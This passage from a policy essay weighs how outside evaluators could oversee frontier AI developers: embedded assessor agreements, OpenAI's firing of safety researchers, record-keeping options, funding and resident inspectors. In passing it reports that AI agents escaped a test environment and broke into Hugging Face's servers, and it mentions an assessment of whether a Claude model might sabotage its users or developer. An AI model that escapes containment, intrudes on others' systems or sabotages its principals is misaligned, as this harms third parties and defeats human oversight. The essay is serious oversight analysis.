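Meanwhile, the arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company can't veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

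Redactions are easier to accept if someone who has read the original can judge them. METR (2026) did this in March, using four criteria to assess Anthropic's redactions to a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen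 the relationships.

The terms would affect how the assessors dealt with a case like V3. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), if an employee told the team about the switch, the team could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team proved it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the team could say so. OpenAI can't ask the team to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

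Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter limits for a six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public about an untested V3. But its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

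### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers

The previous month had shown how much an outside investigation can depend on the company's goodwill. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the end of September OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

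OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

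The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and warned that the company might use the firings to justify ending METR's work or narrowing auditors' access.

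Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company can have a legitimate reason to fire somebody who mishandles secrets, even if that person also talks to auditors. OpenAI chose METR again in November, so the worst of the researchers' fears didn't come true. METR's new work includes a search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

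But whichever account is accurate, OpenAI alone decided which conversations were proper and what happened to the people who had them. Other employees may now say less to an evaluator, especially since they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. A broker, by contrast, must still answer the SEC's requests even if it fires the clerk who handles them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the same objection to Anthropic's arrangement. The company can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR has too few staff and shares a building with some employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside because of such ties. That may be too strict for a field with few qualified people, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about its warning threshold counts in its favor. The objection that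 Anthropic can withdraw access is harder to answer. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and an evaluator inside an AI company would need a similar legal right to stay.

### Three ways to hold the records

| | Central pool | Developer keeps the records and opens them on request | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft risk | One break-in could expose every developer | A break-in exposes one developer, but copies sent to regulators add risk | No large new store of data, but more people with inside access |
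| Speed | Search at any time | Days or weeks for each request | Minutes or hours, if the inspector knows what to ask |
| Cost | Building and guarding the system | Low until a regulator makes many requests | Mostly skilled staff |
| Main weakness | Shows only what developers send | Regulators must already suspect something | Inspectors may grow too close to the company |

A pool that copied the CAT and collected everything would be a bad idea because the full records include model weights, methods for getting past safeguards, and tests that show which models are best at hacking. The CAT's critics worry about the theft of investors' trading histories, but stolen weights could let a criminal or a foreign government run the model.

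Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses.

The pool would be much safer if it held only fingerprints, version numbers, times and decisions, while developers kept the tests and weights. It would also be small. If five developers each created 1,000 model versions a month, with 20 records per version, they would send 100,000 records a month in total. The CAT takes in that many events, on average, every seventieth of a second. The system could run the search for untested models every night. Version numbers and dates might still reveal a developer's plans to its competitors, so access would need limits.

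Leaving all the records with the developer is the cheapest option and the closest to blue sheets, and it has the same faults. Regulators have to know what to ask for, and the developer chooses what to send. Commitments fix part of this, because a developer that has already deposited fingerprints of its files can't rewrite them undetected when a request arrives.

Resident inspectors are best at noticing things that no one thought to record, such as a safety team that has stopped objecting. They are also expensive. Placing 20 inspectors at each of five developers would cost $60 million a year, assuming $600,000 per inspector for pay, travel and equipment. That is well under half of the CAT's 2026 budget, but 20 people would still be a small team for a company with thousands of employees and many AI agents.

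### Fees or public money

Evaluators now get their money mostly from developers and voluntary contributions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its project, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace.

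An evaluator that a developer hires and pays has a reason to please the developer, which can choose someone else next year. Refusing payment avoids that problem but leaves the evaluator dependent on donors. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator, and that governments and industry make sure evaluators have enough money and access. Funding alone won't make evaluators independent if developers still choose them.

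A compulsory fee would help, provided a public body collected it and chose the evaluators. Splitting the $60 million equally would cost each of the five developers $12 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year with Accenture. An equal split would be hard on a small developer, but charging for each record or test would be worse because it would reward developers for recording and testing less, much as a charge on CAT messages would have discouraged quotes.

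The fee could instead depend on the computing power used for training. If developers used a total of 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, the fee for the model in the example would be $1.1 million. That seems fairer, but it would give developers another reason to understate how much computing power they used.

Congress could pay for the work directly, which would make evaluators less dependent on the companies. But their budget would then depend on each year's politics, as the CAT's would under the SEC's proposal. A shortage of money would matter more for AI evaluators than for the CAT, because testers couldn't keep up with new releases. Congress could also set the budget and recover the money from developers, as it does for the SEC through fees on securities sales. With only about five companies paying, the law would have to stop any one of them from withholding its share during a dispute.

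### Does a handful of developers need a database?

The SEC needs a database because trading involves thousands of firms and hundreds of billions of events a day. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading AI developers and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. One could go further and argue that a few good inspectors would make a reporting system unnecessary. Unlike a database, they could read the original files, ask the engineer why V3 replaced V2, and judge whether the hacking test was any good. A database might also take years to build, as the CAT did.

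That is a good argument for sending inspectors first, but a weaker one against standard records, because inspectors need records to examine. The SEC had the right to examine Citigroup's records throughout the fifteen years of missing trades and never noticed the gap. An inspector who arrives in June can't watch what happened on the morning of 10 May. If the server's log doesn't name the model version, she must rely on the memory of the company's employees, and some of the work may have had no human witness.

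Records also let others check the inspectors. An inspector who has worked beside the same engineers for three years could become as selective in enforcing the rules as the NASD was with its dealers in the 1990s. If the developer deposits its fingerprints with an outside body every day, the inspector's successor can later see which untested models she missed.
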